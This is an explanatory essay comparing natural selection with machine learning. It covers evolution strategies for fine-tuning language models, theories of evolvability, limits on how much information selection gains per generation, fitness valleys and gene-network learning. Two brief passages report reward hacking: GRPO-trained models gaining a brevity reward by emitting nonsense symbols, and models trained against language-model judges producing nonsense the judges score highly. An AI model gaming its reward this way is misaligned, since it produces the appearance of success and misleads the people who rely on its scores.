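The sum is N times the covariance between the scores and the perturbations, so evolution strategies compute the selection term of the Price equation from a sample. In terms of the Lande equation, the programmer has supplied a population that varies equally in every direction. Unlike the rabbits, this population can move in any direction, but it has to spread its sample over all of them.

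Suppose the score is linear, meaning that the gradient is the same everywhere, and that there are d parameters. Each perturbation has a component along the gradient and components at right angles to it. Weighting by the score makes the components along the gradient add up, since a copy that went the wrong way gets a negative weight. The sideways components are unrelated to the score and partly cancel. The average update therefore moves α along the gradient and about α√((d − 1) ÷ N) sideways. We can measure how well it points by its cosine with the true gradient, which is 1 for the right direction and 0 for a right angle:

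cosine ≈ √(N ÷ (N + d))

| Parameters | Copies scored | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 0.71 |
| 7 billion | 30 | 0.00007 |

On a linear score, a step whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.01 gains only 1% as much as a step of the same length along that gradient. To reach a cosine of 0.9 with a million parameters, the program would have to score more than four million copies per step.

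### Thirty copies of a language model

These numbers suggest that evolution strategies should be hopeless for language models with billions of parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) nevertheless tried them on such models in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, with a population of only 30. Earlier experiments had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million parameters.

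They fine-tuned models, which means they further trained models that had already learned from large amounts of text. The main task was Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a few given numbers. They compared evolution strategies with two forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. GRPO compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same question.

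| Model and size in parameters | Before training | PPO | Best GRPO | Evolution strategies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies did better than the other methods on all seven models tested, with the same number of scored answers for each method. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for every evolution-strategies run but tuned the settings for each reinforcement-learning run. In a second task, they rewarded the model for short answers. Without a penalty for straying too far from the original model, GRPO sometimes earned the reward by producing short strings of nonsense symbols. Evolution strategies didn't do this in these runs.

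The difficulty of estimating a gradient makes the comparison look more lopsided than it is. Reinforcement learning uses backpropagation, but the score usually applies to a whole answer of perhaps hundreds of tokens. Backpropagation can calculate exactly how to make each token more likely, but not which tokens deserved the credit. GRPO's corrections are therefore noisy as well. Qiu and colleagues argue that this noise grows with the length of the answer, because reinforcement learning makes a random choice at every token. Their method perturbs the model once and then lets it answer without further randomness.

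Independent tests have given mixed results. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on four mathematics and reasoning tasks, and GRPO did better than evolution strategies in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the gaps were four percentage points or less, but on Countdown the one-billion-parameter Llama model reached 37.6% with GRPO and 15.2% with evolution strategies. Qiu and colleagues had reported a similar 16.8% for evolution strategies on that model, but only 14.5% for GRPO. At least for that model, the two studies differ mainly in their GRPO results, and a weak GRPO baseline may explain some of the advantage Qiu and colleagues found for evolution strategies.

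*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compares evolution strategies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on a four-billion-parameter model. After 300 steps, evolution strategies beat GRPO on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points. It seems safe to conclude that evolution strategies work at this scale, but not that they are generally better than reinforcement learning.

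Evolution strategies may have worse side effects than GRPO. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and also tested its existing ability to choose sensible endings for short passages. With evolution strategies, the model made nearly all its gains on Countdown in about 200 steps, but its accuracy on the older skill kept falling as training went on, eventually to about 10% below its best. With GRPO, that accuracy remained stable. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in turn. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but rose slightly with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, its score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO.

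The method has a clearer advantage when it is hard to backpropagate from the score to the parameters. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, ask a model a factual question in one conversation, ask in another whether it knows the answer, and compute a score from both replies. Evolution strategies need only that score, and on five models they improved a measure of how well the model's claims to know an answer predicted whether it answered correctly. Some of the researchers also worked on the Countdown study, so this isn't an independent replication.

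### Why such a poor estimate works

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that the estimate is as bad as the formula predicts, but most of its error is harmless. With seven billion parameters and 30 copies, the model moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as along the gradient. If the score hardly changes in most sideways directions, the model can move in them without getting worse.

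The sideways movement does some harm, because a trained model is near a peak in many directions and large random changes damage it. Dailey and colleagues observed this in a seven-billion-parameter model learning small Sudoku puzzles. For most of training, all 30 perturbed copies scored worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving.

A simplified case shows how that can happen. Suppose general damage from each perturbation lowers a copy's score by 5 points, and the component along the gradient adds or subtracts about 1 point. The damage is about the same for every copy because random perturbations in a space with so many dimensions have nearly the same length. The copies then score around 5 points below the parent, and the best of 30 scores about 3 below. But the differences between their scores still depend on which way each copy moved along the gradient. Averaging 30 weighted perturbations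 makes the sideways movement about 5.5 times shorter. Damage grows with the square of distance, so it shrinks thirtyfold, to 0.17 points. If α equals σ, the average still gains a full point along the gradient, and the parent improves by about 0.8.

Natural selection on an asexual population couldn't make this move. If every mutant does worse than its parent, the mutant lines all shrink and the population stays where it is. Evolution strategies can use failures because the program subtracts the average score and moves away from the worst copies and towards the best.

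Some of the experiments by Dailey and colleagues test this account directly:

- They gave a model 300 perturbations and rescaled each to several sizes. Directions that did relatively well at a large size usually did relatively well at a small size too.
- They moved the parent a short distance towards the best copy alone. It improved, but more slowly than with the weighted average.
- They used perturbations small enough for some copies to beat the parent. Training went more slowly, because small irregularities in the score hid the differences between good and bad directions.
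- They varied the population size and found that the gain per step stopped growing at around 30 copies, when the damage from sideways movement had become small.

The same paradox appeared in an image classifier with 60,000 parameters that started from random values, so it doesn't require a trained language model.

Earlier work suggested that the number of parameters exaggerates the difficulty of fine-tuning. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning could work about as well when restricted to a space with far fewer dimensions. Qiu and colleagues thought this might explain why their small population worked. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, cite later evidence that a few directions account for most of the improvement in reward, and that random changes have a good chance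 of including some of them. The cosine in the full space is still almost zero, but low dimensionality means that most of the remaining movement has little effect on the task.

But the sideways movement accumulates. If it is a random walk, the squared distance from the original model after T steps should be α²dT ÷ N. With Hoy and colleagues' settings, 100 steps should move the model about 87, and the measured distance after the first task was 87.28. GRPO reached about the same accuracy by moving the model only 1.00, in a nearly perpendicular direction. Directions that don't matter for Countdown may matter for general knowledge, which would explain some of the forgetting.

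Small populations have not replaced backpropagation for pretraining, the initial stage in which such models learn from text. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that evolution strategies need large populations for this stage. The models fine-tuned by evolution strategies with 30 copies had already gained most of their abilities through backpropagation.

### What a learner can't find out from scores

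In 2006 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a theory of evolvability that makes precise the question of whether a process guided only by overall performance can, given enough time, learn everything that other learners can. An organism faces varying conditions, such as heat, drought or the presence of a sugar, and its genotype encodes a rule for when to respond. Its performance is how well this rule agrees with an ideal rule, averaged over the conditions it meets. In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants. Selection picks one that performs noticeably better, if there is one, and otherwise one that performs about as well. A class of rules is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal rule in the class without needing an astronomical number of variants or generations.

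Suppose there are many independent conditions and each holds half the time. Valiant proved that rules of the form "respond if all the conditions on this list hold" can then evolve. Parity rules, of the form "respond if an odd number of the conditions on this list hold", can't. The difference is visible even when the ideal list has only two conditions, A and B.

| Conditions on the organism's list | Agreement when the rule is "all hold" | Agreement when the rule is "an odd number hold" |
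| --- | --- | --- |
| C and D | 62.5% | 50% |
| A and D | 75% | 50% |
| A and B | 100% | 100% |

Under the first kind of rule, each correct replacement raises performance, so selection can keep it. Under the second, a list with one mistake does no better than chance, so selection cannot favor it over a list with two. Friedberg's learner failed because it faced the same kind of flat landscape.

Vitaly Feldman showed in 2008 that the limit doesn't depend on the choice of mutations. He compared selection with a learner that can ask only correlational statistical queries. Such a learner can propose any rule and receives an estimate of its correlation with the ideal one. He proved that, for a given distribution of conditions, a class of rules is evolvable exactly when such a learner can learn it efficiently. One half of the proof is straightforward because an organism's performance is itself a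 correlation of this kind. For the other half, he designed genotypes that store the learner's progress and mutations that correspond to possible answers, so that selection picks the correct answer.

A learner that receives only correlations cannot feasibly learn parity, because different parity rules are uncorrelated with each other. The squares of a proposed rule's correlations with all the parities add up to at most one. If the learner receives each correlation to within 0.001, one query can therefore rule out at most a million parities. With 100 conditions there are about 10³⁰ parities, so the learner may need 10²⁴ queries. A learner that sees individual cases, each with the correct response, needs only about 102 of them on average. Each case is an equation about which conditions are on the list, and the learner can solve the equations by elimination, as in school algebra. Nobody knows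 an efficient method for this learner if some of the responses are wrong.

Backpropagation can be subject to the same limit. When a network trains on squared error averaged over a very large number of cases, the correct responses affect each parameter's slope only through a correlation. One backward pass computes a separate correlation for every parameter, while a population has to try different mutants to get comparable information. This makes gradient descent far faster, but on large parity problems nearly all of its correlations are close to zero too. Training on individual cases can in principle extract more information, because averaging discards the details.

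Valiant's model leaves out much of biology. The ideal rule and the mix of conditions stay fixed, other organisms have no effect on performance, and the basic version has no recombination. A process that counts as "efficient" in the model could also take far too many generations in practice. Feldman's equivalence is most informative as a limit on what selection could achieve, because his proof uses specially designed mutations that we have no reason to expect in real genomes.

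## How much information selection can gain in a generation

Valiant's theory separates what selection can learn in a feasible time from what it can't, but a feasible time may still be very long. Several researchers have tried to work out how many bits of information selection can gain per generation.

When a variant goes from a frequency of p to fixation, the population gains log₂(1/p) bits. If the variant starts at one in a million, the population gains about 20 bits, because the variant's frequency has to double about 20 times. Each doubling corresponds to halving a search space, so this is Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation applied to a population.

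Suppose a million asexual animals have two young each, half of the young survive to breed, and survival depends only on genotype. If one parent carries a variant, two of the young will carry it. At best both survive, and the variant's frequency rises from one in a million to two in a million. Culling half of each generation can therefore at most double a genotype's frequency, a gain of one bit, so the variant needs at least 20 generations to take over. If only one in eight of the young survives, the limit is three bits per generation.

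Most selection is much weaker than this. A rare variant with a 1% advantage gains only 0.014 bits per generation.

### The cost in deaths

In *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957), the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane counted the deaths that selection requires to replace one variant with another. If a fraction p of an asexual population has the new variant, and the other animals are less likely to survive by a small fraction s, selection kills a fraction s(1 − p) of the population each generation and p rises by about sp(1 − p). The deaths per unit increase in p are therefore 1/p times the population size. As the variant spreads from a starting frequency p₀ to the whole population, the deaths add up to ln(1/p₀) times the population size.

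If a variant starts at one in a million, replacing the old variant takes a total number of selective deaths equal to 13.8 times the population size, however strong selection is. Weaker selection kills fewer animals per generation but takes proportionally longer. If a species can lose 10% of each generation to selection, it can replace one variant about every 138 generations, a gain of 0.14 bits per generation.

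*Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) converts the loss of fitness from substitutions into a rate of information gain. Kimura estimated this loss at 0.199 per generation on a logarithmic scale, or 0.29 bits after dividing by ln 2. At one generation a year, that would be about 140 million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, in line with his estimate of the order of 10⁸. These calculations ignore drift and assume that each substitution requires a separate set of deaths.

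### Worden against MacKay

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit he first published in 1995. He measures information in the traits of a species, not in its DNA. A species gains one bit, for example, if half its members have blue eyes and half have brown, and later all have blue. He argues that if each pair has n offspring on average, the species can gain at most about log₂(n/2) bits per generation in the long run. With four offspring per pair, that is one bit per generation for all its traits combined. He says the limit holds with or without sexual reproduction, though he acknowledges that his proof isn't rigorous.

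The physicist David MacKay came to a very different conclusion in 1999. In his model, each genome has G sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. The population doubles every generation, and the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. With recombination, it gains on the order of √G bits, or about 10,000 bits for a genome of 10⁸ sites.

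The square root comes from the spread in fitness. Suppose there are 10,000 sites and each is good in a random half of the population. Animals have 5,000 good sites on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and the fitter half averages about 5,040. Recombination then mixes the survivors' genes, which restores much of the spread, and the next cull raises the average by another 33 good sites. Without recombination, each cull uses up variation, and further gains soon depend on new mutations.

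The 40 extra good sites amount to far less than 40 bits, because each site's chance of being good has risen only from 50% to 50.4%. For small changes, the information at a site grows with the square of the distance from 50%, so ten steps in the same direction give far more than ten times as much information as one. In a very large population with free mixing, the totals are roughly these.

| Generations of selection | Average number of good sites | Information gained, in bits |
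| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5,040 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5,320 | 30 |
| 100 | 7,900 | 2,600 |
| 250 | nearly 10,000 | nearly 10,000 |

Worden objects that MacKay never properly defines information and only counts good sites. The count is indeed not a measure of information, but with a proper measure the population still gains more than three bits by the third generation, and averages about 40 per generation over the whole run. The argument for a limit of one bit per generation was based on a single genotype, whose frequency can at most double. But recombination brings the survivors' genes together in genotypes that didn't exist a generation earlier.

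Worden's main objection is that fitness isn't a sum of contributions from each site. A protein's folding depends on its whole sequence, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme fails, so he says fitness is at least a product of many terms. Multiplication alone doesn't change MacKay's result. If each bad site lowers fitness by 1%, the animals with the most good sites are still the fittest, and the same half survives.

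The objection is stronger when a variant helps in some genetic backgrounds and harms in others. Park and Krug (2013), in *Rate of adaptation in sexuals and asexuals*, cite experiments suggesting that such effects are common, and note that recombination can then keep a population stuck on a local peak. If two genes improve independently, they calculate that recombination doubles the speed of adaptation in a very large population. With L genes, it can raise the speed about L-fold if offspring draw each gene from the whole population instead of from two parents. A larger population is a poor substitute for recombination, because the speed of asexual adaptation grows only with the logarithm of population size over the range that matters in practice (Park, Simon and Krug, 2009, *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations*).

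MacKay's figure also depends on how many sites vary at the same time. If only 10,000 of a genome's 10⁸ sites vary in the population, the gain is on the order of 100 good sites per generation, not 10,000.

Worden argues against MacKay with the example of a fish that evolves a detector for electric fields. The organ requires 40 bits of information and raises fitness by 20%. Worden divides its evolution into ten stages, each requiring four bits and raising fitness by 2%. One fish in 16 has a given stage by chance, and the stage takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. All ten stages therefore take about 1,300 generations, so the population gains 0.03 bits per generation. Worden sees no way for sex to speed up the spread of a new trait.

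Sex can allow all ten stages to spread at once, though it doesn't make any one stage spread faster. If each stage helps by itself, recombination can bring them together, and the whole organ takes about 130 generations. If each stage is useless until the previous one is in place, Worden's figure is about right. So whether his limit or MacKay's is closer depends on how many improvements are useful on their own, which probably varies by trait.

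The essay *No Speed Limit For Evolution* raises another difficulty for Worden's limit, which is that selection also acts among sperm. A gene variant can spread this way without any animal dying or failing to breed, like the variants that are over-represented in the sperm of house mice.

Worden uses his limit to argue that the human brain contains little new design. At a tenth of a bit per generation, he estimates that 100 million generations of animals could have put at most 10 million bits into the design of a brain. He counts the two million years of rapid human brain growth as 10,000 generations, which would make a generation 200 years long. At 20 years per generation, there were 100,000 generations, enough for 10,000 bits. That is still only a thousandth of the 10 million, so the error doesn't change his conclusion, but the conclusion wouldn't hold at a rate anywhere near MacKay's.

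### A limit that allows for chance

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure information by how much selection changes the probabilities of different outcomes. They calculate the divergence D between the probabilities with selection and those without it. This is the same divergence we used to compare the seed-making plants' forecasts with the climate, but in bits.

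If two variants at a site would be equally likely without selection and selection makes one of them 90% likely, D is 0.53 bits. If selection fixes one particular DNA letter out of four, D is two bits.

They apply this measure at three levels:

- **Population:** the frequencies of all the genotypes.
- **Genotype:** the genotype of one randomly chosen member.
- **Phenotype:** that member's traits.

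The population level always has at least as much information as the genotype level, since selection can change how varied a population is without changing the average frequency of any genotype. The genotype level has at least as much as the phenotype level, because any information about the traits must come through the genes. A limit on information at the population level therefore also applies to the traits Worden wanted to measure.

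They then define the cost of selection in a generation as

C = the sum of x × ŵ × log₂ ŵ over all genotypes

where x is a genotype's frequency and ŵ is its fitness divided by the population average. C is zero if all genotypes are equally fit. It is 0.013 for the flask of slow and fast bacteria, and exactly 1 if selection culls half the population on genotype alone. When selection is weak, C is about 0.72 times the variance in relative fitness. *information geometry 16* also connects this variance with learning, by a theorem that it equals the square of the rate at which a population learns.

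Hledík and colleagues prove that the gain in D at the population level can't exceed k × N × C per generation, averaged over the states the population might be in. N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents. If selection culls half of each generation, C is 1 bit, so the limit for an asexual population of 1,000 is 1,000 bits. Goetz argues informally for a number of this size, since it takes about n bits to specify which half of n organisms is fitter.

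An asexual population can come close to this limit only when selection is weak. Suppose a mutation arises in one member of a population of 1,000. Without selection, it has a 0.1% chance of taking over. The formulas of Hledík and colleagues give roughly the following figures.

| Selection for the mutation | Chance of taking over | Bits gained | Total cost | Bits per unit of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
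| 0.05% advantage | 0.16% | 0.0002 | 0.0000002 | about 1,000 |
| 1% advantage | 2% | 0.06 | 0.00014 | about 430 |
| Only mutants can breed | 100% | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Weak selection has a low cost because the mutation reaches fixation mostly by drift, and selection only has to raise its chances slightly. Strong selection also makes the mutation spread faster, which adds to the cost without changing the outcome. A population would need nearly 5,000 mutations, each with a 0.05% advantage, to gain one bit, but their combined cost would be only about 0.001. According to Hledík and colleagues, Kimura's and Worden's limits were so much stricter because their calculations left out chance.

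The same holds for maintaining information against new mutations. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites, free recombination and a 1% advantage for the better variant at each site. Selection kept the better variant at a frequency of about 67%. This is only 0.088 bits per site, but it adds up to 88 bits across all 1,000 sites, maintained at a cost of 0.0012 per generation. In further simulations, populations without recombination maintained less information at any given cost.

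Hledík and colleagues calculate that, at that sort of efficiency, a sexual population of 10,000 with a selection cost of 0.03 could gain up to 600 bits per generation. In a million generations, that would fill a tenth of the human genome. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changes in the environment could have reversed earlier gains. Their theorem gives only an upper limit, and real populations may gain far less.

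### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky used the one-bit limit to estimate how complex an organism can be. His argument has four steps.

1. Selection in mammals removes roughly half of each generation, so it supplies about one bit.
2. Each harmful mutation eventually costs one death. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 will spread to about 10,000 animals before it kills one.
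3. Mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in 100 million per generation. A genome with 100 million meaningful letters therefore gains about one harmful mutation each time it is copied, which is about as many as selection can remove.
4. Each letter holds two bits, so the meaningful part of a genome can't exceed 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky wrote a program to check the argument, but it didn't give the expected result. Wei Dai, a reader, rewrote the program and found that the number of sites selection can maintain grows with the inverse square of the mutation rate. At one error in 100 million letters, the limit would be on the order of 10¹⁶ letters, far more than the three billion in the human genome. Yudkowsky added a warning to the essay and advised readers not to cite the calculation.

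The mistake is in the third step, as *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains. Even if every mutation has to be removed by a death, one death can remove many mutations. Suppose that animals carry 10,000 harmful mutations on average, with a standard deviation of 100. If the half with the most mutations dies, the survivors carry about 80 fewer than average, so selection can offset dozens of new mutations per animal in each generation. This is the same square-root effect as MacKay's, and it also depends on recombination to restore the spread. The calculation assumes that the animals with the most mutations always die first, which is unrealistic because many animals die of bad luck.

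The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out a different loophole in a comment on the essay. A genome could in principle hold far more information if it had enough redundancy to correct copying errors, as computers do. He doubted that this matters in real biology, since changing a single letter can be disastrous. Yudkowsky also conceded that one mutation can duplicate a whole gene, so the one-bit limit doesn't restrict how many letters change in a generation.

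Aaronson noted that the argument predicts that no organism has more than 25 megabytes of functional DNA. Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that selection constrains 8.2% of the human genome, or about 250 million letters, which would be about 60 megabytes at two bits each. Many of those letters could change without much harm and therefore hold less than two bits, so the estimate does not cleanly refute the prediction. But it does not support the 25-megabyte figure either, and the argument for that figure has failed anyway.

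### Pass or fail

The one-bit limit also has a counterpart in machine learning. If a test has only two results and a learner passes with probability p, the result carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

Learning whether an attempt succeeded or failed provides an average of one bit of information when the chance of success is 50%, but 0.08 bits when it is 1% and 0.00002 bits when it is one in a million. A learner that nearly always fails therefore learns almost nothing, on average, from each attempt.

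The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a related complaint in a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's paraphrase in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he called reinforcement learning terrible, though better than everything else people had tried. He objected that it can only check the final answer and, if that is right, make everything that led to it more likely, whereas a person would judge the separate parts of the attempt.

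Partial credit is the obvious remedy, but Karpathy said it is hard to decide how much a partial solution deserves. Developers have tried using language models as judges. If training goes on long enough, the model being trained starts producing nonsense strings that the judge scores highly.

Observations can carry far more information than a grade. A model that writes a 1,000-token answer and is graded pass or fail receives at most one bit. If it instead reads a 1,000-token text and predicts each token, and each token carries on average two bits that it couldn't predict, it receives 2,000 bits. Many of those bits aren't useful, because they only reflect which of two equally good words the writer chose.

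The limit on feedback applies to any learner, however intelligent. Suppose the pump with twenty yes-or-no choices gives no water until all of them are right, and the engineer knows nothing about pumps. Random guessing would take about 1,049,000 trials on average. Her intelligence can only halve that, to about 524,000, by ensuring that she never tries the same design twice.

Suppose the flow shows how many choices are right. She can flip each choice in turn and finish in at most 20 further trials. Mutation and selection, starting with ten choices right, need about 59. Both searches become thousands of times faster, but hers is still only about three times faster than mutation and selection, so the feedback matters much more in this example than the kind of search.

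Miller-Dickson and colleagues compared evolution with a Bayesian learner, and their result supports the same conclusion. The learner outperformed the population only when it could choose its own experiments.

Feedback that carries little information can still be enough to learn from if the learner can run many trials and successes aren't too rare. Willison (2026) quotes someone, apparently Karpathy, who attributes "dramatic strides" in coding partly to tests that a program either passes or fails. If a model passes half the time, a thousand graded attempts give it up to 1,000 bits, which add to what it has already learnt from text. Evolution also runs many trials at once, but an asexual population can't combine the gains of different lineages. This part of the limit is specific to evolution, and recombination removes much of it when the gains are independent.

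A thinking designer can also get more detailed feedback by opening the pump or fitting a gauge. A gazelle that escapes a cheetah has seen the whole chase, but selection acts only on how many offspring the gazelle leaves.

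## Looking ahead and generalising from the past

Selection also acts only on the effects that genes have now. If a mutation makes gazelles slower, it becomes rarer, even if a later mutation could turn the slower body into a much faster one.

The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the voice box, shows how natural selection's lack of foresight affects anatomy. On the left side, it goes from the brain down the neck into the chest, loops under the main artery from the heart, and runs back up to the voice box. In a giraffe, the detour adds several metres. Biologists trace the detour to fish, in which the matching nerve runs straight to a gill, passing behind an artery. As the descendants of fish evolved necks, the heart and its arteries moved down into the chest and the nerve stretched with them. Each small increase in length did little harm, while moving the nerve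 to the other side of the artery would have required a large change in how the embryo develops.

The direct route works. In fewer than one person in a hundred, the artery that the right-hand nerve normally loops under develops in a different place, so the nerve goes straight to the voice box, and most of these people never notice. The obstacle to evolving this route therefore seems to be the way embryos build arteries, because many changes to that process do damage elsewhere, whereas an engineer would move the nerve without changing the arteries.

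Yudkowsky's essay *An Alien God* makes the same argument about the human retina, which has its light-sensitive cells behind the nerves. No single mutation could reverse the whole retina, and an animal with a half-finished redesign would be blind. Biologists call this situation a fitness valley, where every route from the present genotype to a better one passes through worse ones.

### Crossing a valley by accident

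Populations sometimes cross fitness valleys. Suppose that either of two mutations alone lowers a bacterium's fitness by 1%, but a cell with both is 5% fitter than the original. Each mutation occurs once per million births, and the bacteria don't exchange genes. The average wait for a successful double mutant depends on population size.

| Population | Average wait in generations | How the population crosses |
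| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | about 1.7 million | One harmful mutation takes over by drift, and the other arises later |
| 10,000 | about 5 million | The second mutation arises in one of the few cells that carry the first |
| 100 million | about 500 | The same, but about 20,000 cells carry one of the mutations at any time |

The middle population waits longest because it is too large for a harmful mutation to take over by drift and too small to contain many mutants. If the first mutation were harmless, this population's wait would fall to about 100,000 generations, since the mutation could persist or spread by drift until the second one arose.

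Wider valleys are much harder to cross. If the improvement needed three such mutations, and each reduced fitness by a further 1% until all three were present, it would take more than three million generations even in the population of 100 million. An engineer who knows that three changes work together can make all three at once.

### As many designers as populations

*An Alien God* also argues against thinking of evolution as one designer. Nobody would build a toaster with one part that sends electricity to the coils and another designed to stop it. But genes that help foxes catch rabbits spread among foxes, while genes that help rabbits escape spread among rabbits. Yudkowsky concludes that there are as many "evolutions" as there are reproducing populations. He adds that this explains much of nature's cruelty. For example, some wasps paralyse caterpillars for their larvae to eat alive. Numbing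 the caterpillar as well might take the wasp almost no extra effort, but it wouldn't help the wasp have more offspring.

The toaster comparison is a little unfair, because it sets one engineer against two populations. Rival engineers also work at cross purposes, as when one designs armour and another designs shells to pierce it. But people can foresee where such a race leads and sometimes agree to limit it, as five naval powers did in 1922 when they signed a treaty capping their battleships. Foxes and rabbits would both save energy if both ran more slowly, but a slower rabbit would be eaten long before foxes evolved to be slower.

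### Whether evolution can learn to generalise

The best reply to the objection that natural selection has no foresight is that it doesn't need any. A person who has learnt to drive in one town can use that experience to drive in another, without foreseeing what they will meet there. Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, suggest that evolution can use past experience in a similar way, and that this might explain how it produces such apparently intelligent designs.

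Their argument relies on gene regulation, in which one gene's product can raise or lower the activity of another gene. These connections form a network that guides an embryo's development, and mutations can strengthen or weaken each connection. If an environment favours two traits together, selection favours connections that make them develop together. Neural networks can learn by a similar rule, often summarised as "neurons that fire together wire together". A network trained this way can store several patterns and restore a whole pattern from a part of it. A gene network could likewise store body forms that selection favoured in the past, an ability biologists call developmental memory.

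Storing old forms could also make new ones easier to produce. Suppose, for example, that an insect's wings and antennae can each be long (+1) or short (−1), and that three past environments favoured different combinations. The product of the two values is +1 if the traits match and −1 if they differ.

| Environment | Wings | Antennae | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Second | +1 | −1 | −1 |
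| Third | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | | | −1 |

Suppose also that several genes have to match to make a wing of either length. Any two of them matched in all three environments, so their total is +3. If the strength of each connection equals its total, the wing genes are strongly connected to one another and have a weak negative connection to the antenna genes. The weak connection reflects only which three environments happened to occur, but it makes short wings with short antennae harder to produce.

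Now suppose that maintaining connections takes resources, and that this weakens each one by one unit. The connections between wing genes fall from 3 to 2, and the one between wings and antennae disappears. All four combinations are then equally easy to produce, including the one that no environment has favoured. If every connection were halved instead, the accidental one would remain, at −0.5.

### A simulation with eight body forms

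Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested this idea on a simulated insect with four body parts. Each part consists of four traits and has two useful forms, such as front wings or no front wings. This gives sixteen useful bodies. Half of them are exact opposites of the other half, so the researchers counted them as a family of eight.

1. A genotype specifies the starting activity of the genes in the embryo and the strengths of the connections between them. The program runs the network until it produces an adult.
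2. Fitness is the adult's similarity to the current target, minus any cost for connections.
3. The program mutates the genotype, changing the connections much more slowly than the starting activity. It keeps the mutant only if it is fitter.
4. The target switches among three of the eight forms. In the main runs it changed every 20,000 generations, for nine million generations in all.
5. At the end, the researchers fixed the connections, gave the network 5,000 random embryos and recorded which adults developed.

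| Conditions during evolution | Adults that developed from random embryos |
| --- | --- |
| Target changes every 2 generations | One compromise form that matched none of the targets |
| Target changes every 4 million generations | Only the first target |
| Target changes every 40,000 generations | The three targets and, less often, three new forms |
| Every 20,000, with random noise in the target or a cost that falls mainly on strong connections | New forms became more common, but the family was incomplete |
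| Every 20,000, with a cost that pushes weak connections to zero | All eight forms |

Without noise or a penalty on connections, the network at first got better at producing both the past targets and the rest of the family. Later it kept improving on the past targets but got worse at the others. Machine learning researchers call this overfitting, and they also use noise and penalties on connections to reduce it. Kouvaris and colleagues then let only the embryo's starting activity evolve towards each of the eight targets. Networks that had evolved with noise or a penalty reached the targets faster, and those with the fewest connections did best.

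None of this requires selection to favour future benefits. A mutation that removes a harmful connection raises fitness immediately, and the greater range of possible bodies is a side effect. In *Evolutionary Connectionism*, Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) make the same point about learning in general, that a connection cannot be made because of a benefit that has not yet occurred. Kounios writes in a thesis that such a system can improve its performance on future cases "without the need for the future to cause the past".

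The improvement depends on the future resembling the past. The eight forms consist of parts that vary independently, so a network with few connections between parts suits them. If the next environment required long wings to go with long antennae, a network without that connection would have no advantage. The simulated insects also never produced a new kind of part. They combined old parts in new ways, which is useful but much less than an engineer can do.

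The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016), a popular account of this research, describes the ability to learn as "an inevitable product of random variation and selection" when they act on connections. The simulation supports a narrower claim, because changing how often the target switched never produced the whole family, and too high a penalty on connections prevented the network from storing anything.

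### What remains to be shown in organisms

The simulation of eight body forms used a single genotype to represent the population average. Szilágyi, Szabó and colleagues (2020), in *Phenotypes to remember*, instead simulated 100 individuals with 100 genes each. Their gene networks had to turn three different embryos into three different adults as the environment changed at random. The population evolved networks that could do all three, and on average their connections resembled those the researchers had worked out by hand.

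Szilágyi and colleagues also measured how many such pathways a network could store, using networks they built directly instead of evolving them. Capacity rose in proportion to the number of genes, by two to six pathways for every hundred genes. In the evolving population, the fittest individual's network replaced that of a random individual each generation. They chose this rule because more realistic selection would have caused too much drift in such a small population. They left open how well such networks generalise to new forms.

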